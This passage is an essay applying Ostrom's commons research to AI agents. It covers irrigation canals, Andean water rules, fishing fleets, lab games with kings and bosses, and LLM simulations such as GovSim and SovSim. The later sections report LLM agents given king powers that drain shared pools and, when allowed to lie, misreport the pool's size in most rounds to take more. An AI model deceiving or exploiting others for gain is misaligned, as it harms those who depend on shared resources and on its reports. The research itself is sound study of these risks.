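Irrigation is the best test of Singleton and Taylor's idea, because almost every canal makes its users unequal. Farmers near the source (head-enders) can take water before it reaches farmers further down (tail-enders), who can't do the same in return. Ostrom and Gardner (1993), in *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, asked why head-enders ever leave tail-enders any water. Their answer is that head-enders may need tail-enders' labour to repair the canal when it silts up or its banks break.

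In an invented example, a canal carries water worth 100 if both groups work on it and 40 if only one does. Working costs a group 25, and the head-enders can use water worth up to 80.

Suppose the head-enders take all the water they can use. The tail-enders get 20 for labour they value at 25, so they stop coming. The canal then carries 40, and the head-enders get all of it, which leaves them 15 after subtracting their own labour. If the two groups split the water evenly instead, each has 25 left, so the head-enders gain by sharing even though nobody could force them to. The split might not be even. Any split that gives the tail-enders between 25 and 60 leaves both sides at least as well off as they would be without a deal, and the actual split depends on how well each side bargains.

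Suppose an aid agency replaces the headworks, the structure that diverts water from the river into the canal, with a permanent concrete one and, for simplicity, that the new system needs no labour. The canal now carries 100 every year. The head-enders take 80, leaving 20 for the tail-enders, who no longer have any labour to withhold. Although the canal is more productive, the tail-enders are worse off than before, when they had 25 left after subtracting their labour.

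The effect should usually be smaller with real headworks, which rarely remove all the work because someone still has to clean the channels. Evidence from Nepal is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. Farmers there traditionally build their headworks from mud, trees and stones, and international agencies have paid for the government to install better ones. Ostrom reports a study by Wai Fung Lam of 150 Nepalese irrigation systems, some governed by farmers and some by the national government. Lam compared their physical condition, the water available in different seasons and the size of the harvest. The farmers' systems did significantly better on all three, after controlling for environmental differences. Who governed the system explained more of the variation than its size, the terrain or the number of farmers.

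The farmers' systems also tended to distribute water more equitably, which is consistent with the bargaining argument. But government systems tend to have both modern engineering and outside managers, so we can't tell from the overall comparison how much of the difference comes from the engineering. Most of these farmers also own less than a hectare, so they are fairly equal apart from their position on the canal.

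Outside help can damage cooperation in other ways. Tang and Ostrom, in *The Governance and Management of Irrigation Systems*, describe Tanrwan, a village in the Indian state of Bihar, where farmers already repaired their channels twice a year and patrolled upstream to stop illegal diversions. In 1978, a development agency set up a formal association there, with bylaws closely modelled on a 42-clause template. It required the farmers to line 3.1 kilometres of channel with bricks and to adopt a water rotation that didn't suit their land. Officials then failed to release the water on schedule. When the farmers waited for the earth to settle before laying the bricks, the agency mistook the delay for a lack of cooperation. People later accused the association's leader of embezzling materials, and nobody had kept the records that could have settled the matter. The farmers ended up cooperating less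 than they had before the agency arrived.

Ostrom describes a similar problem with enforcement when a few powerful users can set the rules for everyone. If those users must enforce the rules themselves, they save trouble by making rules that others are willing to follow. If an outside authority enforces the rules, they no longer need that goodwill and can write rules that favour themselves. So a central enforcer could strengthen a powerful AI agent's position if the agent's operator had the most influence over what the enforcer enforced.

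Applying the canal bargain to any AI agent, a community can ask what the agent's operator would lose if the other members stopped contributing. If the agent draws on an archive that volunteers keep correcting, its operator needs them in the way a head-ender with mud headworks needs the other farmers' labor. Once the agent has copied the archive and can make the corrections itself, its operator needs the volunteers less, as a head-ender needs the other farmers less after getting a concrete dam.

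### A village where everyone can see the water

The anthropologist Paul Trawick spent three and a half years studying irrigation in a valley in southern Peru. *Successfully Governing the Commons* (Trawick, 2001) describes Huaynacotas, a village of about 1,080 people who share two mountain springs. Water is so scarce there that one full round of irrigation takes two to three months, even in a good year, and crops may get only two waterings before the rains come.

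The rules leave almost nothing to anyone's discretion:

- Water goes to each part of the village's land in a fixed order. Within each part it starts at the lowest field and moves up, whoever owns the fields and whatever they grow.
- Everyone floods level terraces to the same depth, so the amount of water a family uses depends on how much land it has.
- Families with more land owe more labour and materials for the upkeep of the canals and tanks.
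- Two elected officials divide the water, and the male heads of household take turns at the job, so knowledge of the system does not stay with a few people.

Owners of neighbouring fields usually irrigate on the same day, so they watch one another, as Ostrom's irrigators did. Everyone knows where the water should be and roughly how long each field should take. Theft is also noticeable because it delays others. Where a day has three turns, one stolen turn delays everyone further along the canal by a third of a day.

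Trawick argues that this gives people a strong reason to behave, because cheats must also wait longer for their next turn. That seems a little optimistic, since a lone thief gains an extra watering and adds only hours to a cycle that lasts months. Trawick also concedes that the effect of a single theft fades across the village. The delay probably does more to expose cheating than to remove the gain from it. In the compliance condition, it raises *p*, the chance of getting caught, to near certainty.

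Penalties range from losing one turn to losing the water for a field for the rest of the year. One man, the head of a fairly wealthy family, took water out of turn and threatened the official if he objected, and he and his sons prevented any penalty for several years. But everyone knew what they were doing, and the other villagers gradually shut them out of social life. Partly as a result, the family sold its land and moved to the city. Water officials told Trawick that this was the only persistent case anyone could remember, and other people had not copied it.

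This is a rare description of a community dealing with a member too strong for its ordinary sanctions. The community succeeded slowly, and only because the family had to live among the people it was robbing. An AI agent has no social life to lose, so the same pressure could work only if its operator has one.

In the two other villages that Trawick studied, the order of watering depended on the landowner's status in one and on the type of crop in the other. Fields that got water on the same day could be far apart, and the order could change from one round to the next. People often couldn't tell a theft from a legitimate turn, and both theft and favouritism were common. Nobody in Huaynacotas keeps records of thefts, so Trawick's comparison relies on what he saw and what people told him. Corporaque, in another valley, uses a fixed order in dry years and a flexible one in wet years. In one month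 of a dry year, 291 people managed to irrigate there, compared with 205 in the same month of the following year, when water was plentiful.

Huaynacotas gives up flexibility so that ordinary people can check on one another, and a community with AI agents could do the same. If it required every agent to act in a fixed order, at a fixed pace and in public view, a very clever agent would have few chances to use its cleverness, but the agent would also be less useful to everyone. The method also depends on a physical resource that moves slowly enough for a person to watch.

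### Roving bandits

Huaynacotas had years to deal with its bully. *Globalization, Roving Bandits, and Marine Resources* (Fikret Berkes and colleagues, 2006) describes what happens when a community has much less time. The term "roving bandits" comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who stays in one place has a reason to leave his victims enough to go on producing, because he will rob them again next year, while one who keeps moving takes everything.

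Berkes and colleagues applied this to fishing fleets and traders who serve world markets, with sea urchins as their main example. Demand from Japan led to urchin fisheries in one region after another, as buyers turned to new coasts when older fisheries declined. In Maine, where few people had wanted urchins before, the catch boomed from the late 1980s and then collapsed. The state had experience of self-governance, since its lobster fishers are well known for defending their local territories. But nobody had needed rules for urchins, and by the time the need was obvious, much of the stock was gone.

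Boundaries fail first in such cases. A village may have no recognised right to keep a boat out, or may never have claimed that right for a species with no market value. Monitoring is also difficult at sea. Baggio and colleagues note that fishing communities could often watch the waters near their own shores but struggled as boats began to work over much larger areas. Graduated sanctions work only if the offender stays long enough to face a second penalty. The fleet loses almost nothing by being banned from an empty bay, so *L*, the later loss from getting caught, is close to zero.

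Clear rules about who may fish could solve part of this, and Baggio and colleagues found that such boundaries matter most when the resource moves. But people have to agree on the rules in time. Ostrom observes that users seldom organise until they see that a resource is becoming scarce, because the effort seems pointless before then. They then have to meet, reach a compromise and find a way to enforce it. A fleet that can empty a bay in a season or two will do so before the users finish, even if they do everything right.

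Conflict can also break out before any rules form. At Chilika Lake in Orissa, India, people from outside the traditional fishing communities began to compete for the catch in the 1990s. The dispute turned violent in 1999 and ended in the shooting of four community members. The national government stepped in to mediate, but according to a later account cited by Cox and colleagues, the mediation had not yet worked.

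Of these cases, roving bandits are probably the closest to current AI agents. An agent that visits thousands of websites belongs to none of them, can act before the people who run them notice, and moves on when a site blocks it. It can do this without being more intelligent than anyone. Berkes and colleagues concluded that local rules were not enough, and that institutions with wider authority would have to slow the exploitation and give the fleets a reason to conserve. They still saw a role for local management, but at least in this case the evidence favours some authority above the community.

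### Coalitions against the strongest

In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed accounts of small societies around the world, including many foragers, whose members had no strong leaders and shared things fairly equally. Boehm argued that some people in every group would like to dominate, and that these societies stay equal because the rest act together to keep them down. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers dominate the leaders. His account differed from a common explanation, that such people are too few or too mobile for a hierarchy to develop.

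The methods resemble graduated sanctions. People begin with gossip, criticism and ridicule, then ignore the offender's orders, and may finally desert him, expel him or kill him. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, the anthropologist Richard Lee found that people deliberately insult a successful hunter's meat so that he doesn't come to think of himself as a big man. Lee also recorded how the men of the community ambushed and killed /Twi, a man who had already killed others, with poisoned arrows. The women then joined the men in stabbing the body with spears, so that everyone shared responsibility and no single person could become the target of revenge.

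All this works only if the people willing to act together are stronger than the strongest member. A band of twenty adults can control a man who fights as well as three others, since that takes only four people, but it could do nothing about one who fought as well as a hundred. Weapons help human groups meet this condition easily. James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza of Tanzania, pointed out that every man there owns weapons that can kill, and can use them on someone who is asleep. This evidence from people who live without a state supports Hobbes's observation about secret plots and confederacies.

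David Erdal and Andrew Whiten, replying to Boehm in 1994, questioned how united these coalitions are. They argued that the ethnographies mostly show individuals refusing to let anyone get ahead of them, which they called counter-dominance, and that the group seldom acts together. A forager can resist a bully alone because he can find his own food or join another band. People who relied on an AI agent for their income or information could not leave so easily, so they would need an organised coalition, which is harder to keep together.

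Others doubt how far back the pattern goes. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that human societies in the late Pleistocene, more than about 12,000 years ago, were probably much more varied than the small mobile bands anthropologists have tended to use as the model, and that some were settled and hierarchical. If so, humans can form coalitions of the weak under suitable conditions but have often failed to do so.

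### How far these cases extend to AI agents

None of these field studies includes a member who can outwork or outfight all the others together without any human help. In Huaynacotas, the richest fifth of households have between two and three hectares of irrigated land each, and the poorest two-fifths have one hectare or less. Even a fishing fleet has a crew who must eat and sleep, and an owner whom a court can fine. Powerful people also get their power largely from other people, who can desert them.

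The inequalities in these cases are mostly in position, wealth and mobility, with much less field evidence about skill. Ostrom cites work by Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap on fisheries, where differences in skill and knowledge often prevent fishers from agreeing on how to divide a quota. The best fishers stand to lose a lot from equal shares. This suggests that a very skilled AI agent might cause trouble while a group is still making its rules.

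Field studies can only cover commons that lasted long enough to attract a researcher, although the reviews do include failures. Huaynacotas, which became a model of self-governance, is itself a selected case because it was one of the few communities in its valley that never had to govern a landlord. In colonial times and afterwards, Spanish-speaking landlords came to dominate nearly every other community there. They also took Huaynacotas's low-lying land, but the villagers pulled back their boundaries and kept the landlords from settling among them. Elsewhere in the Andes, according to Trawick, estate owners turned communal water into private property, and the spread of their water-intensive alfalfa accompanied the destruction of terraces and the loss of proportional shares.

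## Laboratory experiments with unequal human players

Strong members of real communities usually differ from their neighbours in several ways. The man who stole water in Huaynacotas, for example, had money and also sons to back him up. In a laboratory, researchers can give one randomly chosen volunteer a single advantage and keep everything else equal, which makes it much easier to see what that advantage does.

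### The power to take everything

Ostrom and the economists James Cox and James Walker ran one such experiment, reported in *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011). They put 280 undergraduates into 70 groups of four. Nobody knew who else was in their group, and each group played only once, for real money.

In 36 of the groups, the members shared a common pool of 40 tokens. A token was worth $3 as long as it stayed in the pool. Each member could move up to ten tokens into a private account, where a token was worth only $1, and the four then split whatever was left in the pool. If a member took *t* tokens and the whole group took *T*, that member earned

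*t* + 3 × (40 − *T*)/4 dollars.

A member who takes one more token earns $1 but loses 75 cents from their own share of the pool, for a net gain of 25 cents. Each of the other three members also loses 75 cents. The group earns $120, or $30 each, if nobody takes any tokens, and $40, or $10 each, if everyone takes the full ten.

The groups played under one of three conditions:

- **Baseline:** all four members chose at the same time.
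- **Boss:** three "workers" chose first. The boss saw how much they had left and then chose, with the same limit of ten tokens.
- **King:** three "peasants" chose first, and the king could then take everything they had left.

Groups with a boss earned slightly less than the baseline groups, but the gap was well within what chance would produce (p = .71). With only nine baseline groups and eight boss groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Groups with a king earned far less than either, and chance would very rarely produce gaps that large (p < .01 in both comparisons).

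We can infer the kings' average behavior from the reported figures. Each peasant could have taken $30 from the pool but left $13.41 of it, so about $70 remained when the king moved. The king then took about $48, which included the $30 any member could take and $18.16 that the peasants had left for the group. About $22 stayed in the pool. The other $98 lost two-thirds of its value when members withdrew it, so they received only about $33. The group therefore earned about $55 of a possible $120.

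By the same arithmetic, the average king earned about $21.60 and the average peasant about $11. If the king had taken nothing, he would have earned $17.60 and each peasant about $23. Taking gained him $4 and cost the three peasants $36 in total. He would have earned more, $30, if all four players had held back. But the peasants also left less in the pool than the baseline players did (p = .02), presumably because they expected the king to take a lot, so part of the damage happened before he acted.

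The other 34 groups played a version in which the shared fund started empty. Each member began with $10 and could contribute any of it to the fund, which tripled the money before the four split it. Every outcome in the common-pool game has a counterpart here with the same payoffs. Peasants behaved much the same in both versions, but kings took an average of only $0.63 from the fund the peasants had built up, and their groups earned about $71. Giving bosses the last move did some harm in this version (p = .05).

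Cox, Ostrom and Walker explain the kings' behaviour by reciprocity. When the pool starts full, each token a peasant takes looks slightly greedy. When it starts empty, each contribution looks like a gift, and kings were reluctant to take from people who had just given them something. *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 2012) adds that models cannot explain the difference if they assume that how much people care about fairness does not depend on what others have done. If the reciprocity explanation is right, a resource that exists before anyone contributes to it, such as a forest, is harder to protect from a powerful member than one the other members have visibly built.

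The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence that kings do harm. The researchers doubled the number of king groups after they noticed the gap, to check that it was not a fluke of a small sample. But adding players after looking at the data makes a chance result more likely to pass a statistical test, and the difference in group earnings passed only narrowly (p = .04). A later experiment had a similar result. In *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2024), groups played repeatedly, so the weaker players could respond to what the strong player had done before. Unequal power still reduced earnings, and it again did more harm when people were taking from a pool than when they were contributing to a fund. The weaker players ended up with less than the strong one only in the taking version.

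### The power to punish

*Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) studied groups in which everyone could punish but one member could do it much more effectively. Players first decided how much to contribute to a shared account. They then saw each other's contributions and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each unit spent on punishment reduced the target's earnings by more than one unit, and the size of the reduction depended on who was punishing.

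The researchers compared four versions of unequal groups with two versions of equal ones, controlling for the average punishing strength in each. In a hypothetical example, each member of an equal group of four removes 3 units for every unit they spend. The matching unequal group would have one strong member who removes 6 and three weak members who remove 2 each, which also averages 3.

Nikiforakis and colleagues thought the result could go either way. A strong punisher might be able to keep order alone, and the others would know who was responsible for punishing. But a strong punisher also has less to fear from the others. If the three weak members in the example each spend one unit punishing the strong one, they remove only 6 units, while three equals would remove 9. The group also depends on that one person's willingness to punish.

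The unequal groups cooperated as much as the equal ones and were just as efficient. The strong members contributed about as much as the weak ones, punished more and still earned more.

The strong punisher's power is very different from the king's, so this result is less at odds with the king result than it looks. A king gains money by using his power, while a strong punisher pays to use it and can take nothing from the shared account. The other three could also punish the strong member, though less effectively, so the result is weak evidence about a member whom nobody can hurt. In earlier experiments by Nikiforakis and Normann, cooperation broke down when punishment was too weak, so at some level of inequality the weak members' fines presumably stop deterring the strong one, who can then free-ride safely.

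A strong member can also settle who should punish. In another experiment, one randomly chosen member of a group of four could steal half of what each of the others had. Any one of the three victims could pay to recover everything for the whole group, so a second payment would be wasted. The victims could not discuss who should pay. In some groups they all faced the same cost, and in others one of them faced a slightly lower cost. In the second half of the experiment, a thief who was caught also paid a fine.

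| | Equal victims | One stronger victim |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervening costs less than the victim lost** | | |
| Someone acts against the thief | 73% | 81% |
| Exactly one person acts | 50% | 66% |
| Players steal, once there is a fine | 39% | 21% |
| **Intervening costs more than the victim lost** | | |
| Someone acts against the thief | 44% | 60% |
| Exactly one person acts | 35% | 53% |
| Players steal, once there is a fine | 63% | 41% |

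The stronger victim did most of the punishing, often at a net loss. Its advantage was tiny and seems to have worked mainly by making it obvious who should punish. A capable AI agent could play this role in a community, since checking and reporting breaches might require very little from its operator. But the strong player in this game was always one of the victims, so the experiment could not show who would act if the group's usual enforcer were the thief.

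### When the target can hit back

Players in the experiment by Nikiforakis and colleagues never learned who had punished them, so they could not take revenge. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which revenge was possible. 120 people in London played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, with a chance to punish after each round. A weak player could spend one unit to remove one from the partner, and a strong player could spend one to remove four. Everyone played 50 rounds with a partner of equal strength and 50 with an unequal one, and could sit out any round.

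The researchers expected stronger players to punish and weaker players to give in, as happens among cleaner fish. These fish feed in pairs on the parasites of larger "client" fish. When the female cheats by biting a client, her male partner, who is larger than she is, chases her. She behaves better next time and never chases him back.

Human players who had defected were most likely to switch to cooperation if their partner had cooperated, and adding punishment did not make the switch more likely. Weak players retaliated against strong partners in about a fifth of the few cases where they could. Strong players retaliated against other strong players about as often, but weak players never retaliated against each other.

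In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) then tested whether the all-or-nothing choice explained the earlier result. Players in the new game chose how many seconds to cooperate, from none to five, and whoever stopped first earned a bonus. Strong players could now give up one unit to remove six from the other player. Their punishments still did not increase cooperation.

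Players in the 2015 experiment cooperated more often with strong partners, an effect that these tests could miss. Weak players cooperated in 77% of rounds with a strong partner and 70% with a weak one, while strong players did so in 84% of rounds with a strong partner and 78% with a weak one. Perhaps the threat of a heavy fine made people cooperate even though actual fines did not. Pairs are also a poor model of a village, because people can easily take a fine from a single rival as an insult.

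### The power to replace people

A model by Hilbe and colleagues predicts that a player who can replace partners can exploit them far more than an equal could. In their experiment, one person in each group played a Prisoner's Dilemma with two partners at the same time for 60 rounds. In 29 groups, this "double player" could also replace one partner every ten rounds with someone who had been idle and earning nothing. In the other 17 groups, the double player could not replace partners.

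Hilbe and colleagues counted a double player as an extortioner if he cooperated clearly less than his partners did and if the partner who cooperated more earned more, so that giving in was worthwhile. Thirteen of the 29 double players who could replace people met both conditions, compared with one of the 17 who could not.

The extortioners earned an average of 27.1 cents per game and their partners 16.1 cents. In the groups where the double player could replace people but did not extort, each side earned 22.1 cents. The two sides together made almost as much under extortion (43.2 cents, against 44.2), so the extortioners mostly moved money from their partners to themselves, whereas kings destroyed far more than they gained.

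The few partners who resisted soon lost their places, and the questionnaires suggest that many of them regretted resisting by the end. Partners who cooperated half the time or less had about a 51% chance of being replaced at each opportunity, compared with 17% for the others. The power to replace people increased cooperation overall, but the cooperation rate alone does not show who benefited.

Sixteen of the 29 double players who could have exploited their partners in this way did not, although the rules allowed it and it would probably have been profitable.

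### Unequal access to water

Farmers at the head of an irrigation canal have first claim on the water, but they need the labour of farmers at the tail end. Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues (2012), in *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas*, turned this situation into a game for 120 villagers in Colombia and Thailand and 40 students in Bogotá and Bangkok.

Five players sat in fixed positions along an imaginary canal, from A at the top to E at the bottom. In each round, each player received ten tokens and decided how many to invest in the canal. Then A took as much of the water as he liked, B took what he liked of the rest, and so on down to E. A unit of water was worth the same as a token the player had kept. The players could not talk, and they learned only the group's totals.

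The canal needed a lot of joint investment to work well. Ten tokens produced no water, 25 produced 40 units and 41 produced 95. Purely selfish players would invest nothing and keep their 50 tokens, while a perfectly cooperative group could earn 104 per round. The actual groups averaged 72 over the first ten rounds.

Players near the top took more than those near the bottom, and E got back less than he put in. But when A took a large share, the group invested less in the next round. It invested an average of 22.6 tokens after rounds in which A took a fifth of the water or less, and 17.7 after rounds in which A took half or more. The drop matters because a group that invests 22 tokens gets 40 units of water, while one that invests 17 gets only 20.

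Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas (2011) reached a similar conclusion when they compared games of this kind in the laboratory and the field. They likened the upstream players to Olson's stationary bandit. If upstream players take a very large share, the downstream players revolt. So a group can survive unequal access as long as the advantaged player depends on the others and has to interact with them again.

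After ten rounds, the players in the 2012 experiment voted on a new rule, and 22 of the 32 groups chose to take turns at being first. Players then invested heavily when their turn to go first was coming up, took most of the water when it came, and invested less in the other rounds. Mainly because of this, average earnings across all groups fell from 14.4 to 13.3 units per player per round, although the players' total earnings became more equal.

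Seven groups chose a quota of one-fifth per player. An inspector checked the players only when a die came up six, and anyone over the quota had to return the excess and pay 6 units more. A player who took 20 units too many would therefore pay 26 with probability 1/6, an expected loss of about 4.3, which is too small to deter a selfish player from taking the 20. The quota still made the shares more equal, much as the low fines in Ostrom's cases seem to have worked for reasons beyond their size. Janssen and colleagues also report that groups reacted more strongly to greed under this rule, investing 26.9 tokens after A took a fifth or less and only 14.8 after A took half or more. But the groups chose their own rules, so some of this may reflect the kind of people who vote for a quota.

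### Letting the players talk

In *Environmental variability and collective action* (2012), Anderies, Janssen and colleagues gave 105 students in 21 groups 40 seconds to chat before every round of a similar game, but banned threats and promises of side payments. In the first ten rounds, the groups earned about 77 tokens per round, compared with 57.5 for selfish players and 97.8 for ideal cooperation, or roughly half of the possible gain from cooperation. The silent groups in Colombia and Thailand had achieved about two-fifths, but the games differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the chat.

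The chat records show that talking helped some groups cooperate but failed in others. The group that did best in the second ten rounds had quickly agreed to invest five tokens each and leave water for the people downstream. In the group that did worst, the player in position D said he or she would be content to keep 50 cents a round, investing nothing and using no water. The player in position E kept complaining about getting no water and sometimes refused to invest. The others did not change their behavior, and in round 14 the canal deteriorated until it delivered no water. Without D's help, they never managed to restore it. Groups with more unequal harvests generally earned less.

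Most of these experiments are small. An earlier laboratory version with chat had only six groups, so Jarke-Neuert (2023), in *Coordination and cooperation in asymmetric commons dilemmas*, repeated it in Hamburg with more people and an analysis plan registered in advance. The shared resource was an internet connection. If the group had paid for 40 kilobytes per second, player A could use 25 of them, which left 15 for B and nothing for the other three. Players far down the line again invested more after receiving a fair share, and the relationship was stronger than in the original. It is still a correlation, because nobody assigned some groups a generous player A and others a greedy one.

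### Which inequalities cooperation survived

Cooperation held up when members differed in punishing strength, and partly held up when some had first access to the water. It also continued when one player could replace the others, though often on bad terms for them. It came closest to collapse when one member could seize the whole pool. This pattern depends less on the size of the advantage than on whether using the power is profitable in itself and whether the strong player will need something from the others afterwards. The member who could seize the pool profited from every token taken and, in a single round, needed nothing more from anyone.

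That single round also limits what the king game can show, because it sets *L*, the later loss in the compliance condition, to zero by design. Members could not talk, make a rule, expel anyone or find out who the king was. This is much closer to a fishing fleet emptying a bay than to Törbel. The 2024 experiment addressed part of this objection by repeating the game, but its players still lacked the means of self-government that Ostrom studied.

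Using students as subjects probably matters less than critics might expect. In the irrigation game, students and villagers invested similar amounts, but students took larger shares when they had the chance. In the first ten rounds, students in position E always took all the water that reached them, while villagers in that position left about a quarter of it in the canal. Some villagers said afterwards that one should not take everything.

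Scruples like these affected all the results. The average king left $22 in the pool when taking it would have earned him nearly $2 more, and most of the double players who could replace people did not become extortioners. An AI agent might have stronger scruples than a student or none at all, so the amount of exploitation in these games is a poor guide to what an agent would do, even with the same incentives.

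The strong players were also ordinary people, whose advantage was given to them by the researchers and, in most of these games, explained to everyone in the rules. The experiments did not make them better planners or more persuasive speakers, and they could not hide moves or find loopholes. Anderies and colleagues gave their players a quiz on the rules, which is the closest these experiments come to measuring skill. Quiz scores made no difference while conditions were stable, but once the water supply or the state of the canal began to vary, groups with ten percentage points more correct answers earned about 3.4 tokens more per round. This result compares whole groups, so it does not show what happens when one member understands the game far better than the other four.

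## Simulations in which one AI agent has more power or skill

Researchers have started to run games like these with AI agents in place of students and villagers. The agents use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and usually write down their reasons before each move. These reasons can help explain why a commons collapsed, although they don't always reflect how the agent made its choice.

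### Groups of equal agents

Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) in 2024, and later simulations followed its design. In its fishing version, agents with equal rights choose at the same time how much to catch each month and then discuss it freely. The game ends after 12 months, or earlier if the stock collapses. Only a small fraction of the models they tested kept the fish alive, and most of the others failed to predict the long-term effects of their catches.

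Newer models can preserve a shared resource when it is plentiful. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of the same model played households that share an energy reserve. Each agent had instructions to keep its own electricity running but none to conserve. Together the households needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from the reserve each round. When the reserve could replace at least that much per round, copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all kept it near or above the level at which it refills fastest. When it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, the agents practically emptied it within 24 rounds in 29 of the 30 runs.

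The households could have avoided this by switching off some of their flexible demand or storing more of their daytime surplus in the reserve. The researchers calculated that a single planner with the same options would have kept the reserve up. Letting the models reason for longer greatly reduced Gemini's overuse but had no detectable effect on the other two. Unlike the GovSim agents, these agents could not talk to each other.

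Group size matters too. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three small models write and code strategies for using a shared resource, some for selfish users and some for public-spirited ones. They simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and instruction earned more. When the users' agents played in groups of four, the population ended up 91% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 64, it reached only 15%, and selfish instructions dominated.

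The rules of the game partly explain the difference. If one member of a group of four takes a double share while the rest hold back, the stock in the next round is about 16% smaller. In a group of 64, it shrinks by less than 1%, so the greedy member hardly notices the damage.

Stronger models have not solved the problem of overharvesting so far. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in teams of five copies of the same model. The teams picked apples in an orchard where a picked apple grows back only while other apples remain nearby. Every team eventually stripped the orchard, though the agents could not communicate and had to discover some of the rules themselves.

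### Adding a boss or a king

In all these simulations the agents had equal rights. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, changed that by adapting the "Bosses and Kings" experiment to AI agents, in a simulation called SovSim. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they leave in the pool doubles at the end of each round, up to the cap of $120, so they can take $60 between them every round without shrinking it. If they leave less than $12, the pool is gone for good. An agent that takes *z* dollars when *R* dollars remain at the end of the round earns

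*z*/3 + *R*/4 dollars,

which is the payoff from the human experiment. Three of the four conditions also come from there: equals, a boss with the same $30 limit as everyone else, and a king with no limit. Borah added a king who can lie, who also tells the others how much is in the pool before they choose. They cannot see the true figure, but they know that the king's may be false.

Borah ran each condition five times with each of eleven models. The table shows the number of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds. The last column shows how far a model's survival rate fell, on average, from its own rate among equals.

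| Condition | Runs that survived, out of 55 | Average fall in survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equals | 52 | – |
| Boss | 36 | 34.5% |
| King | 15 | 72.7% |
| King who can lie | 7 | 87.3% |

The first two falls are too large to attribute to chance. The last is less certain, because a closer analysis of six of the models found no clear further drop in how long the pool lasted once kings could lie (p = .34). Lying mainly gave the king a larger share. Kings who could lie gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, and most of the models gave figures that were too low.

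Bosses did no detectable harm to the human groups that shared a pool, but in simulations with the same six models, they shortened the pool's life by an average of 3.2 rounds. Removing the limit on what the boss could take shortened it by another 3.7 rounds. The limit seems closer to a central enforcer than to Ostrom's graduated sanctions, Borah's comparison, because the software made it impossible for the boss to take more than $30 and no other agent had to notice or punish anything.

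Results varied widely by model. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, survived all five runs under an unrestricted king. In one run, the king took nothing in the first round, writing that this would encourage the peasants to hold back. The peasants took $12 each. After that, GPT-4o's kings took a moderate amount, around $20 a round, until the final round, when they took about $75 because there were no future rounds to protect. Gemini 3.1 Flash also survived every run with a king. Its peasants took more than an equal share in every round, and the king compensated by taking less.

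GPT-5 survived every run with a boss and none with a king. When kings could lie, GPT-4o survived three of five runs and Gemini 3.1 Flash survived none. So an agent that behaved well with limited or even unlimited power did not necessarily behave well once it could also deceive the others.

Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral letters in tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to check whether the models were acting out stories about greedy kings. The results hardly changed.

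The comparison with human kings is less reliable. Borah reports that GPT-4o came closest to them, taking $17.40 in the first round against their average of $18.16. But the $18.16 leaves out the first $30 of the roughly $48 that the human kings, who were students, took. GPT-4o took far less than that, and of the six models compared, only Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini took more. The students played a single round, though, so they had no future income to protect.

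### Why understanding the rules was not enough

A selfish king in SovSim has a good reason not to empty the pool. If the three peasants take $12 each, $84 remains. A king who takes all of it earns $28 and ends the game. A king who takes $24 earns $23 and leaves $60, which doubles to $120, so the king can earn another $23 in the next round. In the compliance condition, the gain *g* from emptying the pool is $5 and the later loss *L* is $23 per round. The king suffers this loss even if nobody catches the king, because there is no money left to take.

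Borah tested whether six of the models could do this kind of reasoning, with 50 questions on each of four skills. The models calculated almost perfectly how the pool would regrow. All six scored between 92% and 96% when choosing between taking the maximum at once and following a sustainable plan that yielded more in total. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount every time, yet as king it destroyed the pool almost immediately in every run. Another model, o4-mini, recognised every false announcement in its test, but its pools lasted only 1.2 rounds on average when the king could lie.

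The written reasons suggest several explanations. GPT-4o-mini calculated its earnings for the current round correctly but ignored later rounds. In one run, the peasants left $78, and the king calculated that taking $72 would earn it $25.50. Taking $18 would have earned it $21 and refilled the pool.

Llama 3.3 failed more gradually. Its peasants identified $60 as the sustainable total and took $45 between them. The king then took $60, leaving $15, which grew to only $30. The sustainable total was now $15, but the peasants chose to take $9 each, which still looked moderate, and the pool collapsed.

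With o3, o4-mini and often GPT-5, the peasants caused much of the depletion. They expected the king to take whatever they left, so they took the maximum of $30 each. This leaves $30, which can grow back to only $60 even if the king takes nothing, and the peasants can then take all of it in the next round. The students who played peasants also left less when they faced a king. Better strategic reasoning doesn't help here if it leads each agent to conclude that restraint is pointless.

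Across all eleven models, the pool collapsed sooner when the leader took a larger fraction of what the others had left (a correlation of −0.86). Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the resource. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, since money the leader takes cannot regrow. It is also weak evidence about whether the peasants' distrust came first.

All four agents in a run used the same model, so SovSim varies power but not skill. The agents could not talk, punish the king, form a coalition or vote for a limit. The villagers of Huaynacotas needed years of social pressure to deal with one bully, and SovSim's peasants had no way to apply such pressure. SovSim therefore shows how badly things can go when power is unequal and there are no institutions, but it does not test whether Ostrom's principles would have helped. Borah also did not include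 any of the strongest models of late 2026.

### A model that trusts announcements

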